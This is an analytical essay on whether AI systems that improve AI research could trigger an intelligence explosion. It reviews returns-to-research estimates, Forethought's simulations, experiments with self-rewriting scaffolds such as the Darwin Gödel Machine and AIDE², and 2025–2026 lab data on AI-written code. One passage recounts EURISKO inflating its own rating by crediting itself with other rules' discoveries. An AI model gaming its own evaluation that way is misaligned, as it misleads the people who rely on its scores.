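Software is the closest available comparison for AI research. The best data come from chess, because the developers of Stockfish, a leading open-source chess program, estimate how many Elo points each update adds. Epoch AI, a research organisation, converted these points into the extra computing power that would have produced the same gain. It measured effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes.

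The data for other fields include only an average rate of improvement over several years. Epoch AI therefore used a Bayesian method, which starts with a wide range of plausible values for r and adjusts them to fit that average rate. The next table shows these results alongside Eth and Davidson's rougher estimate for algorithms in general.

| Field | Measure of effort | Measure of results | r | Uncertainty |
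|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | tests of proposed changes | equivalent computing time | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| Image recognition | authors of papers | computing needed for training | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | authors of papers | training data needed | 1.6 | could be below 1 |
| Linear programming | authors of papers | efficiency of solvers | 1.1 | could be below 1 |
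| Logical satisfiability | authors of papers | efficiency of solvers | 3.5 | could be below 1 |
| Algorithms in general | US programming jobs and computing degrees | median gain on large problems | about 4 | very rough |

The standard error for chess implies a 95% range of roughly 0.5 to 1.1, so none of these figures is clearly above or below the threshold. For language models, Eth and Davidson mention only a preliminary analysis by Epoch AI, which suggested an r at least as high as for image recognition.

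Epoch AI gives most weight to chess because its data are best. Eth and Davidson prefer image recognition because it is closer to today's AI research. Both choices are reasonable, but they give estimates on opposite sides of 1. Even the chess data measure effort incompletely. Stockfish improved suddenly in 2020, when it adopted neural networks, but a count of Stockfish tests leaves out the wider research that developed them.

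In a young field, the estimate of r depends heavily on how widely the field is defined. Suppose a chess program becomes 16 times as efficient, which is four doublings. If the number of people working on chess programs doubles five times over the same period, r is 0.8. If the number working on all game-playing programs doubles only two and a half times, r is 1.6. Erdil and colleagues would like to use the data to choose the best measure of effort, but they found that often none of the available measures explains progress significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect. A value of r can be calculated for any two quantities that grow steadily, whether or not one causes the other.

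A steady record also can't separate λ from β. For example, r = 2 whether λ = 1 and β = 0.5 or λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, but in a closed loop the first pair gives a feedback exponent of 1.5 and the second gives 1.25. Estimating λ and β separately requires a record in which effort and progress vary over time. Erdil and colleagues developed models for such records that combine a steady trend with small random changes and occasional jumps, like the one in 2020.

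### How fast AI software improves

Estimates of r for AI depend on rates of algorithmic progress. Researchers usually measure this progress by how much less computing a newer method needs to reach the same performance. Most of the estimates Eth and Davidson collected are for training a system, but some are for running it.

| Task | Measure | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, 2012–2019 | training efficiency | 16 months |
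| Image recognition, 2012–2022 | training efficiency | 9 months |
| Image recognition, 2012–2017 | running efficiency | 15 months |
| Language models, 2012–2023 | training efficiency | 8 months (range 5 to 14) |
| Language models, from late 2021 | cost of running | 3.6 months |
| Translation | training efficiency | 4 to 6 months |
| Go | training efficiency | 4 months |
| Atari games | data needed for training | 10 to 18 months |

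The 3.6-month figure includes cheaper hardware and lower profit margins, so it overstates progress in software. The eight-month figure leaves out *post-training enhancements*, such as fine-tuning a finished model or giving it tools. A single enhancement often improves performance on a particular kind of task as much as using five times the computing for training would. Eth and Davidson settle on a doubling time of about six months for both training and running models.

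The two training estimates for image recognition differ partly because of their methods. OpenAI got 16 months by tracking the computing needed to reach one fixed level of performance. Epoch AI got nine months with a method that also counts algorithms that work only with more computing. This difference is enough to change the conclusion, because r is 1.4 with a doubling time of nine months but 0.8 with 16 months and the same growth in researchers.

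Dependence on scale is also a problem for estimates of progress in language models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large gains when training uses a lot of computing but small gains when it uses little. Crediting researchers with the whole gain assumes they could have achieved it without the extra computing.

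### From 1.4 to 1.2

Eth and Davidson argue that the raw figures leave out two kinds of progress. Post-training enhancements multiply the gains from better training, which might raise r by up to a factor of 2. New capabilities might double it again, since a more capable system is worth more than extra copies of an old one. They estimate that r is between 1 and 4, but lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a loop with fixed hardware.

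That range includes very different outcomes. Suppose the first doubling of software takes a month and there is no stepping-on-toes effect. With r = 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so the fourth isn't complete until month fifteen. With r = 2, each takes about 71% as long as the one before, and the equation gives a total of less than three and a half months for infinitely many doublings.

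Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) makes the adjustments one at a time. It measures software by how many AI researchers the same chips could run, and converts gains in ability into an equivalent number of extra researchers.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting figure, from image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes systems more capable | 2.8 |
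| Add post-training enhancements | 4 |
| Computing for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No new scales of hardware to explore | 1.7 |
| Returns fall by 2030, before full automation | 1.2 |

The evidence for the first adjustment is thin. Small machine-learning experiments suggest multiplying r by 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5, so Forethought uses 2. Without this adjustment the final figure would be 0.6, because all the later adjustments also multiply r.

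Forethought also made an estimate that counts only efficiency. It lowered the initial 1.4 to about 1, because doubling training efficiency may improve running efficiency by less than a factor of two, then raised it to between 1 and 2 to account for techniques that let finished models run on less compute. Forethought concludes that r is fairly likely to be above 1 even without gains in capability. However, this estimate leaves out the last three steps in the table, which would lower it to between 0.3 and 0.6 if they reduced it by the same proportions. The case for acceleration therefore depends heavily on how much extra ability adds to research, which nobody has measured directly for frontier AI.

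The cut in r from 4 to 3 also seems small. In Forethought's equations, researchers and computing for experiments matter equally. If both had grown at the same rate, holding computing fixed would halve r to 2, and the remaining steps would bring it to about 0.8. Forethought defends the smaller cut by arguing that the most important experiments use about as much computing as the latest models, so growth in computing has made these experiments larger without allowing more of them. It adds that post-training work needs less computing.

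### Simulated explosions

Forethought then simulates what happens after AI automates all AI research while the stock of chips stays fixed. It assumes that 30 AI systems replace each human researcher, each as capable as the person but thinking 30 times as fast, so together they do 900 times as much intellectual work. The simulation has four uncertain inputs.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
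| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns ratio, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Years of recent AI progress left before the limits | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings of pace when researchers double | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The initial speed-up is far below 900 because researchers duplicate work and experiments need computing power. Forethought's growth equation gives a speed-up of about 15. Another team asked five AI researchers to estimate the speed-up in all AI progress, and their answers ranged from 2 to 20, with an average of about 5. If software accounts for half of progress, that average corresponds to a tenfold speed-up in software. Forethought chose a lower median partly because earlier AI systems may already have made the easy improvements.

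To gauge how far software is from its limits, Forethought estimates that training the first fully automated researchers might take 10^28 calculations, while a human brain performs about 10^24 in a lifetime of learning. Matching human learning would therefore reduce the calculations needed by four factors of ten, give or take two. Forethought guesses that better data and learning methods could reduce them by another four to ten factors of ten beyond the human level. In recent years, computing and software together have raised effective training compute about tenfold a year, so each factor of ten counts as one year of progress. As software approaches the limit, r falls steadily to zero, and at the median it drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance.

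In about 60% of the simulations, at least three years' worth of AI progress at the recent rate happens within one year, and in about 40% it happens within four months. For at least ten years' worth of progress, the figures are about 20% within one year and 10% within four months. The recent rate includes progress from both software and computing, so three years of progress requires about six years' worth of software improvement.

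A hand calculation of the median case shows that the feedback contributes little. A constant eightfold speed-up in software progress would bring four years of overall progress in one year. Including the feedback still gives about four years, because each doubling at first takes only about 3% less time than the one before, and later doublings take longer as r falls. The median forecast therefore depends mostly on the size of the initial jump. Faster-than-exponential growth matters mainly in the more extreme simulations, where r starts well above 1 and the limits are far away.

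When the simulation has AI take over research gradually, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises from about 20% to about 30%. This version starts from a median r of 1.7, because software is less advanced when the simulation begins, and it leaves more room for improvement. Allowing for the time needed to train each new system hardly changes the results.

Forethought has little faith in the specific percentages and warns that only the first digit deserves attention. In *how quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a reader argued that the paper still understates how crude the estimates are, and feared that the formal presentation would make them look like real evidence. For example, Forethought's estimate of about a 60% chance of acceleration follows almost automatically from choosing a median of 1.2 and a range from a third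 of the median to three times the median. With a median of 0.8 and the same proportional range, the estimate would be 40%.

### People and computing grew together

AI laboratories have added researchers and chips at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to progress. Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have historically improved at similarly rapid rates, perhaps because better hardware lets people try more complicated ideas. It considers its results compatible with an explosion driven by software alone, but not strong evidence for one.

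*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes counting both staff and computing, and weighting the growth of each by its share of spending. It cites an Epoch AI estimate that total staff at frontier laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Suppose a laboratory's staff doubles every year, its computing for experiments quadruples every year, and computing takes two-thirds of its research budget. If efficiency doubles every eight months, or 1.5 times a year, r is 1.5 when measured against staff alone. Weighted effort doubles about 1.67 times a year, which reduces r to 0.9.

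A closed loop with a fixed stock of chips might do much worse. If the spending shares also describe how much each input contributes, adding AI researchers would increase only a third of research input. The ratio that determines whether the loop accelerates would then be 0.3, and r would have to exceed 3. But if better software proportionally reduced the compute each experiment needs, the laboratory could run more experiments on the same chips, and the ratio would remain 0.9.

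Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily researchers can replace computing. They fitted two models to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Labour could replace computing in the basic model, but not in the one that allowed for the growing size of frontier AI models and so of the experiments. The conclusion therefore depends on whether useful experiments have to grow with frontier models. The laboratories could help by publishing how much computing they use for experiments, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes this in the data it asks for.

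Even a reliable estimate of r for efficiency might not show whether progress will accelerate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research in which some tasks still require people. More efficient software adds AI labour, but the remaining human tasks limit progress until AI becomes capable of doing them. The model calculates one returns ratio for efficiency and another for capability, and the smaller ratio determines whether progress accelerates.

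For example, let λ be 0.75 and β be 0.5, and suppose that AI labour grows in proportion to technology. The ratio for efficiency is then 1.5. Suppose also that a 1% rise in technology reduces the share of tasks that only people can do by 0.2%, and that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. The ratio for capability is then 0.6, so the loop would slow down. If the share fell by 0.4% instead, the ratio would be 1.2 and progress would accelerate. We can't infer how quickly that share will shrink from a record of falling computing costs.

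### What better measurements could settle

Experiments could separate causes that are hard to tell apart in the historical record. A laboratory could randomly assign different amounts of computing to similar research teams and compare the algorithms they produce. If teams with little computing did almost as well as the others, a shortage of computing would be less likely to hold back automated researchers. Testing models of several sizes could show whether an improvement found in a small model also works in a large one. Eth and Davidson suggest investigating whether historical advances such as the transformer depended on rapidly growing hardware.

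It would also help to train models with old and new algorithms on the same data, then with the same algorithm on old and new data. Much of what researchers count as software progress may come from better training data, which might be harder for AI systems to produce than better code. The main obstacle is cost, since an experiment at the frontier can require as much computing as a full frontier training run, which few organisations can afford.

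No such measurement would settle how a loop behaves in the long run, because returns can rise or fall later, as Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. A loop might have a feedback exponent of 0.9 until capability has risen a thousandfold, and 1.2 after that. Early measurements would suggest that the percentage growth rate would keep falling, but capability in the equation would eventually reach infinity. If the exponents were reversed, early measurements would wrongly suggest an explosion.

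Ord adds that measurements of AI capability are too noisy to show much about a loop near the threshold, where small differences in the exponent change its long-run behaviour. He recommends also looking at whether returns are rising or falling, and at how quickly and how far developers can shorten the generation time.

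## Evidence from controlled experiments

Experiments can hold fixed some of the causes that are mixed together in historical records. One kind tests the feedback loop directly by having a program rewrite part of itself and observing whether one improvement leads to others. The other kind tests only how much capability adds to effort, by having people work with and without AI tools or having AI systems attempt a fixed research task.

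### Compilers and EURISKO

The simplest self-improving program is the optimising compiler, which can change only its own speed, and only once. The time it takes to compile its own code might fall from ten minutes to eight in the first round and then stay at eight.

EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed from the late 1970s, could rewrite its own rules of thumb for making discoveries, because it stored them in the same form as the discoveries themselves. Lenat won a national war-game tournament in 1981 and 1982 with fleets the program designed, though he gave himself more than half of the credit. One rule earned a high rating by listing itself as a discoverer of other valuable rules. The program eventually ran out of useful changes to make. In the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky likened it to Engelbart's tools, which did too little to speed up work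 on the next tools.

### Programs that rewrite their scaffolds

Most recent systems combine a fixed language model with an editable scaffold. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) began with a short program that prompts GPT-4 for several improved versions of some code and returns the best one, then had the program improve its own code. Its average score on a pattern-finding task rose over one to three rounds with GPT-4 but fell with the weaker GPT-3.5, where only 12% of the runs improved it by at least 3%. After four rounds, one GPT-4 version beat the original on five new tasks, raising the score from 21% to 75% on one kind of logic puzzle but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on an assignment problem.

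In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a coding agent that edits its own tools and working methods. The system keeps an archive of working versions. In each round, it picks one, has that version modify itself, and tests the result on programming tasks. An early success was a tool that edited specific lines instead of replacing whole files. After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best version solved 50% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, up from 20% at the start.

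In that system, a handwritten procedure still decided what the agent should try to improve next. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made this procedure editable too. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², in which one research agent repeatedly rewrites another and keeps any version that gets a new top score on a set of AI research tasks.

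| System | What could change | What stayed fixed | Rounds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STOP | the improving program | GPT-4 | 1–3 | from 61%, rising on average |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | the agent's tools and workflow | the model and the archive's rules | 80 | 20% to 50% |
| Hyperagents, coding | the agent and its method of improvement | the model, the tests and the choice of parents | 80 | 14% to 34% |
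| Hyperagents, reviewing papers | the same | the same | 100 | 0% to 71% |
| AIDE² | the agent being rewritten | both models and the agent doing the rewriting | 99 | 0.703 to 0.778 |

The main AIDE² run therefore had a protected level in Yudkowsky's sense, since its improvements never reached the agent that was making them.

The Darwin Gödel Machine experiment included a version in which the original agent did all the editing. This version reached 39% on SWE-bench, so 19 points of the full system's 30-point gain did not depend on the improver getting better. Its gains tapered off sooner than the full system's. On a second benchmark, Polyglot, the full system averaged 40.7% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, and the version with a fixed improver reached 28%. This is fairly good evidence that the feedback helped. The archive of earlier agents mattered more, because a version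 that kept only its latest working agent reached 23% on SWE-bench.

Making the improvement procedure editable did not help with coding. Over the same number of rounds, Hyperagents reached 34% on the Polyglot training tasks, while the older system had reached 38%.

### Whether the gains grew

A percentage score cannot show whether progress is accelerating unless one allows for its 100% limit. Suppose an agent that solves 20% of tasks doubles its odds of success at regular intervals. Its score rises to 33%, 50%, 67%, 80% and 89%. The gains are 13, 17, 17, 13 and 9 points, so exponential growth in the odds looks first like acceleration and then like a slowdown. The Darwin Gödel Machine's rise from 20% to 50% quadrupled its odds, but two doublings are too few to establish the shape of its progress curve.

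Choosing the best of many noisy scores also produces apparent progress. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) calculates what happens when a program tries 99 changes that have no effect and keeps each one that sets a new record score. On average, the program keeps 4.2 of them, and its final score exceeds its first by about 2.5 standard deviations of the noise.

The main AIDE² run accepted seven changes, and two further runs accepted two and four, for an average of 4.3. The number of accepted changes is therefore no evidence of progress, though Chen and colleagues warn that their calculation assumes independent errors, which real systems do not have. The timing is slightly more encouraging, because the main run accepted its changes in rounds 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, and pure noise would produce fewer accepted changes late in the run.

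Better evidence comes from four benchmarks that had no influence on which versions AIDE² kept. Its final agent beat the original on all four and matched or beat an agent that engineers had developed over two years. But the version from round 47 beat the final one on two of the four, so the second half of the run brought no consistent improvement. The gains also seem to have shrunk on these outside tests.

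Stricter rules for accepting changes can reduce the noise. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) tested an agent that accepted every update that scored higher. On average, about 46% of the updates it accepted were worse than what they replaced. A statistical test that adjusted the evidence required in each round cut this to about 3%, and the final scores were higher than under other statistical rules.

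### Whether the improver got better

Showing that a program has become better at improving programs requires what Chen and colleagues call a *swap test*, in which an earlier and a later improver start from the same system with the same budget. A rising score does not show this. Only four of the 26 studies in their survey that claimed a better improver had made this comparison.

In Hyperagents, Zhang and colleagues took improvers that had evolved on paper reviewing and robotics and gave them 50 rounds to build a program for grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They held each improver fixed during the test. The original improver's median gain was zero, while the evolved improvers gained 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1. When only the evolved improvers were transferred and they started from the original program, the gain was 0.62. The improvers had become better at improving programs,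 partly by keeping records of past attempts and consulting them.

However, some of the gain came from fixing the original program's answer format, which was wrong and had given it a score of zero. The advantage also faded in longer runs. When the improvers could keep changing for 200 rounds, those that had evolved elsewhere reached 0.64 and those that started from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that could easily be chance. Another 200 rounds raised the accuracy of a good, human-written grading program only from 0.561 to 0.601 on the full benchmark. The system was much better at repairing a broken program than at improving a good one. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

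Srikanth and colleagues put AIDE² through a harder version of the test. They had the agent from round 47 do the rewriting and compared it with the human-engineered agent that had done it until then. Each agent made three runs of 50 rounds from the same starting point. Their average final scores were 0.780 and 0.782. The self-improved agent approached its final score after about 20 rounds instead of 40, which would be an important gain if it held up, but the researchers considered the result inconclusive with only three runs per agent.

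### A better scaffold or a better model

Even the best scaffold is limited by the model it runs, so improvement may stop long before the benchmark reaches 100%. Replacing the model is one way to check whether the benchmark still has room for a better system. When Zhang and colleagues moved their best SWE-bench agent from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its score rose to 59.5%, so there was still room. This result doesn't show whether the agent could have improved further on the old model with more rounds.

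Scaffold improvements may also suit one model better than another. The scaffold evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini more than doubled that model's score on the full benchmark, from 14.2% to 30.7%. It raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score only from 32.0% to 33.3%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6% to 36.8%. A stronger model may already do much of what the scaffold adds, in which case switching to a new model would erase part of the loop's accumulated progress.

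Changing the model itself requires training. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses Gemini models to write programs, tests them automatically and builds on the best. It found a way to run one of the calculations in Gemini's own training 23% faster, which shortened the training by 1%. These figures imply that the calculation took about 5% of the training time, so eliminating it entirely would have saved only that much. Engineers still decided what to optimise and when to train the next Gemini, and DeepMind said such improvements would take months to benefit AlphaEvolve itself. This was only one round of feedback, and for the gains to grow, a 1% saving would have to help the next system find a saving larger than 1%.

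*Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (2026) describes a more direct loop. Several copies of a model work together, and the model then trains on what they achieved, so the improvement goes into the model instead of the software around it. The paper reports useful gains but leaves to future work the problem of making them come faster in each cycle.

*AI4AI-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can design better training methods, the step that such a loop depends on most. Agents have four hours to improve the training algorithm in each of ten research projects. A score of 0.1 matches the existing algorithm, and 1.0 is the best possible result. Six AI systems in 29 configurations averaged 0.166, and the best reached 0.250, a sixth of the way from the existing algorithm to the optimum. More than half of the submissions that changed anything did not alter how the model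 learns. Those that did scored 0.226 on average, against 0.126 for the rest. With more reasoning effort, the share that tried to alter how the model learns rose from 8% to 64%, so the low scores may partly reflect what agents choose to attempt. The benchmark does not feed the improved algorithms back into the agents, so it measures only one step of the loop and cannot show whether progress accelerates.

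### Speeding up people

In early 2025, METR tested whether AI tools made experienced programmers faster. Sixteen developers brought 246 tasks from large open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. They took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed. Before the trial they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Surveys in which researchers estimate their own speed-up are therefore weak evidence about the strength of a feedback loop.

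METR began a follow-up later that year and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (uncertainty range: 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Many developers had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, which probably removed the cases where AI helped most. METR thought the tools had become more useful since the first trial, but it did not trust the new estimates and decided to redesign the experiment.

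The first trial does not show that AI slows down AI research, because its participants were maintaining mature software in which they were already experts and used tools that are now more than a year old. Even a perfect trial of this kind would measure only how much faster people finish tasks, not whether the finished work leads to better AI.

### A faster program is not a faster loop

Anthropic compares successive models by giving each one the same code for training a small language model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible. The best result was about 3 times the original speed in May 2025 and about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

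This is rapid progress in one research skill, but it doesn't mean that AI research went 52 times faster. Suppose a project needs 10 hours of running this code and 40 hours of other work. The project takes a little over 43 hours with the May 2025 speed-up and a little over 40 with the April 2026 speed-up. The model's score rose seventeenfold between those dates, but the project became only 7% shorter. This is an example of Amdahl's law, since the 40 hours of other work limit how much faster the whole project can get.

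The code was also easy to improve. Engineers at a leading laboratory have already spent years optimising their real training code, which is why AlphaEvolve's 23% improvement to one calculation was valuable. The task leaves out the fishing-out effect too, because every model starts from the same slow program. In a real loop, the next model would start from the code that was already 52 times as fast.

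The rise from 3 to 52 also doesn't show what constant effort would achieve, because Anthropic's staff and computing power grew between the two dates and the newer models benefited from both. The task measures what each model can do, not how much earlier models contributed to the improvement. Measuring that contribution requires figures for the whole laboratory.

### Measuring the feedback exponent

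The feedback exponent p depends on how much the pace of improvement changes when capability rises. When a self-improving program becomes more capable, a better program does the improving, but the program also becomes harder, or perhaps easier, to improve. Chen and colleagues prove that ordinary runs, however many, cannot separate these two effects if the system's current state completely determines its improver.

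An experiment would have to vary the improver and the system being improved independently, by having early and late improvers each work on both early and late systems. The table below shows invented results for two levels of capability, measured on a scale where a system with twice the score can do twice as much useful work.

| | Starting from a system at level 1 | Starting from a system at level 2 |
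|---|---|---|
| Improver at level 1 | gains 10 points | gains 5 points |
| Improver at level 2 | gains 20 points | gains 10 points |

An ordinary run would produce only the two results in which the improver and the system are at the same level. Both are gains of 10 points, so progress would be constant-rate, with p = 0. A fixed improver working on problems that never got harder would produce the same record. The other two results show a strong feedback loop, in which doubling the improver's capability doubles the pace, and an equally strong fishing-out effect that cancels it. If the level-2 improver also gained 20 points on the level-2 system, p would be 1 and progress would be exponential.

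Two levels give only one estimate of p, so the experiment would need at least three to find out whether p rises or falls. Every combination would need the same budget, and the final scores would have to come from tasks not used to choose the changes. The experiment would also need many repeats, as the AIDE² comparison shows. With three levels and ten runs of 50 rounds for each of the nine combinations, it would take about a year at the pace of AIDE² if the runs were done one after another. Even then, it would cover only scaffolds around fixed models. To include the models, the experimenters would have to train new ones for each combination.

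## Evidence from AI laboratories in 2025 and 2026

Experiments with scaffolds leave out the slowest and most expensive part of the loop, which is training a new model. AI laboratories do train new models, and since 2025 they have given more and more of the work to their existing models. If this feedback is strong, and staff and computing keep growing at their usual rates, AI capability should now be rising faster than before.

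### How much of the work AI does

The most detailed figures are in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The figure counts lines that went into production and that Anthropic can trace to Claude. People wrote only part of the rest, because some of it comes from automatic code generators. Anthropic's leaders have put Claude's share at 90% or more, but that includes scripts and experimental code.

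The total amount of code grew too. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of them, the other 20% would still be 1.6 times the 2024 amount, so Claude's share could get that high without anyone else writing less code than before.

Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March 2026 it asked 130 members of its research teams how much they produced with a new model, Mythos Preview, compared with having no AI. The median answer was about four times as much, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. METR's earlier trial of programmers showed that such self-estimates are unreliable.

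Research also involves deciding what to try next. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had chosen a poor next step, showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked them what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. It judged the model's suggestion better in 51% of cases for the best model of November 2025 and in 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it judged the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

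In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share was below 1% in February and 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

That month, OpenAI claimed in *Research acceleration* (2026) to have reached its goal of an "automated research intern". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. People still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

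*OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) reports that by mid-August, OpenAI's researchers were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. This ratio measures working time rather than results, so three agents pursuing the same dead end count as much as three that solve separate problems. OpenAI also reported in July that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Because a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less, and the large multiple is partly due to that low starting point.

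All of these figures are self-reported by companies that sell the tools. They are good evidence that AI does far more of the work than it did in early 2025, but they don't measure how much faster the models improve as a result.

### From more code to more progress

Extra work can pile up before it improves anything. Anthropic found that human review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing a large amount of code. Its staff also came up with far more ideas and tools than the company could pursue. By Amdahl's law, if Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 35% faster. The real gain could be larger because Claude also helps with the rest, but it can't be calculated from Claude's share of the work alone.

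Improvements found in small experiments can also fail to carry over to the models a company sells. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of how a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, so it would have improved the next Claude much less than it improved the models in the experiment.

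Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang measured a similar loss among programmers in general. MIT Sloan's summary of their work, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), reports that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. If the two percentages applied to the same people, doubling the number of releases would take about four doublings of activity. The loss may be smaller, because 180% is the largest effect they found and a release may contain more than it used to. Still, a feedback loop gains only from improvements that reach the next model, so lines of code are a poor measure of its strength.

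### Whether capability has sped up

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. Epoch AI found that the best score rose around 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Its updated figure, from September 2026, is 14 points a year since September 2024. The rise from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra averaged about 16 points a year.

The timing is evidence against research done by AI as the cause of the index's speedup in 2024. Claude was writing only a few percent of Anthropic's code then, and as its share rose to more than 80%, the index continued in roughly a straight line.

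But a straight line on this index can mean exponential progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and his co-authors, treats the index as a logarithmic scale, like chess ratings, and estimates that each doubling of training compute goes with a gain of about 4.5 points. The last column of the table uses this estimate to convert each score into the increase in training compute that would have brought the same gain.

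| Model | Released | Index | Equivalent computing (GPT-4 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 1 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 13 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 41 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 570 |

A gain of fifteen index points a year is equivalent to a tenfold increase in computing every year. Progress is therefore constant-rate when measured in index points and proportional-rate when measured in equivalent computing. Growth in equivalent computing would be faster than exponential only if the index's yearly gain were increasing, which hasn't clearly happened since 2024.

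METR's time horizons look steeper because they are plotted as plain durations, not logarithms. The horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and about twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In January 2026 METR calculated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. Later estimates of the recent doubling time are about four months.

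Anthropic interprets the fall in doubling time from seven months to four as a sign that progress is accelerating, but its own examples don't show acceleration within the recent period. Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached twelve hours a year after that. The horizon grew about 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second, so the doubling time lengthened from 2.7 months to four. Three models from one company can't establish a trend in either direction.

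METR found that Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, about the most METR could measure without new tasks. Its measurements therefore can't show how fast the horizon grew during the months when, by Anthropic's count, Claude went from leading almost none of the company's research to leading a quarter of it.

Even with longer tasks, a sharply rising curve would be hard to interpret. Suppose an AI system has a 4% chance of ruining a task in each hour of work, and its developers cut that chance by one percentage point a year. The horizon rises from 17 hours to 23, then 34, then 69, and becomes infinite in the fourth year, even though the error rate has fallen linearly. This is a simple case of Ord's warning, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, that a time horizon can become infinite without unlimited capability. He adds that other systems could still be much better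 even at the skills the tasks measure, by solving harder problems with less computing. A longer horizon also doesn't necessarily shorten the loop's generation time, because it measures how long a system can work, not how fast.

### Computing and money

Other inputs to AI research were growing at the same time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites estimates that the world's stock of AI chips grew 3.3-fold a year and that the computing used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year. Chips matter for research as well as for training. In 2024, about 90% of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments and other work besides final training runs.

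The paper's figures allow a rough estimate of how much computing and algorithms contributed to the index's rise. If training computing grows 4.5-fold a year, it adds about 10 points. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in one 2024 estimate, they add another 7. The total of 17 points is slightly more than the index actually gained, so growth in computing and algorithmic progress at its pace before coding agents existed are enough to explain the whole rise.

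This calculation is rough because few public figures exist on the computing used for training since 2024. A newer estimate is that efficiency across all stages of development grows tenfold a year. With the same growth in computing, that would add 25 points a year to the index, far more than it gained, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong for the recent period.

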